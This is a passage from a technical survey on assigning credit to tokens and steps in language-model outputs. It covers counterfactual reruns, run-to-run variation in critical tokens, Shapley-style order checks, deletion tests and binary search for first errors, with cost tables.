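Zhang's definition of credit requires us to specify an alternative to the choice and the rules for continuing and scoring the text. The survey shows that we can estimate this credit without bias by restoring the same state before the choice, running both options many times under those rules, and averaging the difference in reward. The estimate applies only to that alternative and those rules.

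Someone who doesn't restore the state may be unable to determine even the sign of the credit. The survey proves this with two situations that produce identical records. To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent uses tool A when a hidden setting is on and tool B when it is off. The setting is on half the time, the text before the choice is always the same, and every run succeeds with a reward of 1.

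| Setting | Reward with A, first case | Reward with B, first case | Reward with A, second case | Reward with B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, tool A always works and tool B works half the time, so the average credit for choosing A over B is +1/2. In the second case, the average credit is −1/2. The agent never tries A with the setting off or B with the setting on, so the logs are the same in both cases. No calculation based only on the text, the choices and the rewards can distinguish the two cases, however many logs we collect.

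This problem is most serious for agents that use websites, files or other software whose state the text doesn't fully record. For a single response from a fixed model, the prefix contains nearly everything needed to repeat the choice, and we can run the alternative.

### When a second run gives different credits

The rounding errors that Matteson measured still make it difficult to repeat a choice exactly. The test measured how much these errors change a list of "critical tokens", which are tokens for which replacing the model's choice with the runner-up changed the estimated success rate by at least 0.5. It compared two lists by dividing the number of tokens on both by the number on at least one.

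The token lists from two identical runs that started from the saved internal state had an overlap of 0.63 to 0.96, depending on the model and settings. When one run used the saved state and the other re-fed the prefix, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.90. At the low end, about two thirds of the tokens on each list were missing from the other.

Every disagreement involved an estimate close to the cutoff. Increasing the completions for each choice from 4 to 16 raised the overlap after re-feeding from 0.68 to 0.90. These figures cover only tokens where the model was nearly undecided, so they may not apply to tokens in general.

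Ordinary sampling noise has a similar effect. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a second small sample from the same prefix can give a different number of successes, so it treats the result as a count instead of an exact probability. If the model succeeds one time in five from a given prefix, eight attempts will all fail about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and the prefix will wrongly appear unrecoverable.

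### How to check a token score

Before computing anything, we should write down the question, the alternative and any cutoff. The alternative may be deletion or a neutral phrase for an edit, or the model's next most likely token or step for a choice made during writing.

Left-to-right credit for a response of 20 phrases needs 21 scores, from the empty text to the full response. Adding the phrases in reverse order takes only 19 more. The reverse order credits each pair's interaction to the earlier phrase instead of the later one. Averaging the two orders therefore gives the exact Shapley value if phrases interact only in pairs. For the flattering phrase, the two orders give (1, 0) and (0, 1). A difference between the orders shows that the credit depends on order, but agreement doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel.

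For a fuller check, Gosiewska and Biecek sample random orders, compute each feature's contribution in every order, and report the average and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the contributions. The average estimates the Shapley value. Each use of the flattering phrase contributes 1 in about half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its average is about 1/2 and its range runs from 0 to 1. If the two uses were unrelated and each added half a point, the average would also be 1/2, but both ends of the range would be 1/2 too.

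The interquartile range can fail to show repetition when there are many copies. With five uses of the phrase, each use contributes 1 in a fifth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the middle half of its contributions are all 0. Reporting the minimum and maximum as well would show the variation. Sampling more orders makes the average more precise but won't remove the spread, because the spread comes from interactions.

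Some parts of a response, such as list items or independent lemmas, can be reordered without changing its meaning. We can swap two of them and recompute the left-to-right credits. If the full score stays the same but the credit moves to whichever part now comes first, the credit reflected position. If the full score changes, the scorer itself is sensitive to order. Lu and Datta found a similar sensitivity in a language model that relied on the subject's exact position to choose a verb form. Adding a meaningless symbol at the start of the sentence could cause an error.

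The most direct way to test an edit is to delete or replace the flagged phrase, first alone and then together with each of the other 19 phrases. Deletion takes 20 scores and would reveal the second use of "Great question!". The test wouldn't reveal the repetition if there were three copies, because one would always remain, so it also helps to search the text for repetitions and paraphrases.

To test a choice the model made during writing, we should return to the prefix before the flagged step and sample completions with that step and with the alternative. With 32 completions for each and success rates near one half, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 0.125. We can therefore detect a drop from 0.7 to 0, but we can't reliably detect a change of 0.1.

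If we don't yet suspect a particular step, a binary search takes fewer tests than checking every step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, uses one to find the first error. The search tests the middle of the solution and then continues in the half where the failure must have begun. With 32 steps and eight completions per test, this takes 5 tests instead of 32, or 40 completions instead of 256. The search can choose the wrong step if the solution recovers after a low value, so we should check the steps around the result.

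| Check for a response of 20 phrases | Work |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right credit | 21 scores |
| Reverse order | 19 more scores |
| 50 random orders | Up to 950 more scores |
| Swapping two parts | Up to 20 more scores |
| Deleting the flagged phrase, alone and with each other phrase | 20 more scores |
| Rewriting from the prefix, with and without the flagged step | 64 completions |
| Repeating any of these | The same work again |

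All of these checks except rewriting need only the reward model, and the random orders account for most of their computation. Repeating a measurement matters most when it uses sampled completions. Matteson recommends fixing the order of the arithmetic where possible and reporting how much two identical runs disagree, which takes one extra batch.

The final report should include each token's credit, the range of that credit across orders, and the result of the direct test. For the first "Great question!", it would list a left-to-right credit of 1, an average over orders of 1/2, and a range from 0 to 1. It would also list no change in reward when we delete that phrase alone and a fall of 1 when we delete both uses. For "bad" in "not bad", the credit ranges from −3 to +3, so reporting only a positive or negative credit would mislead readers.
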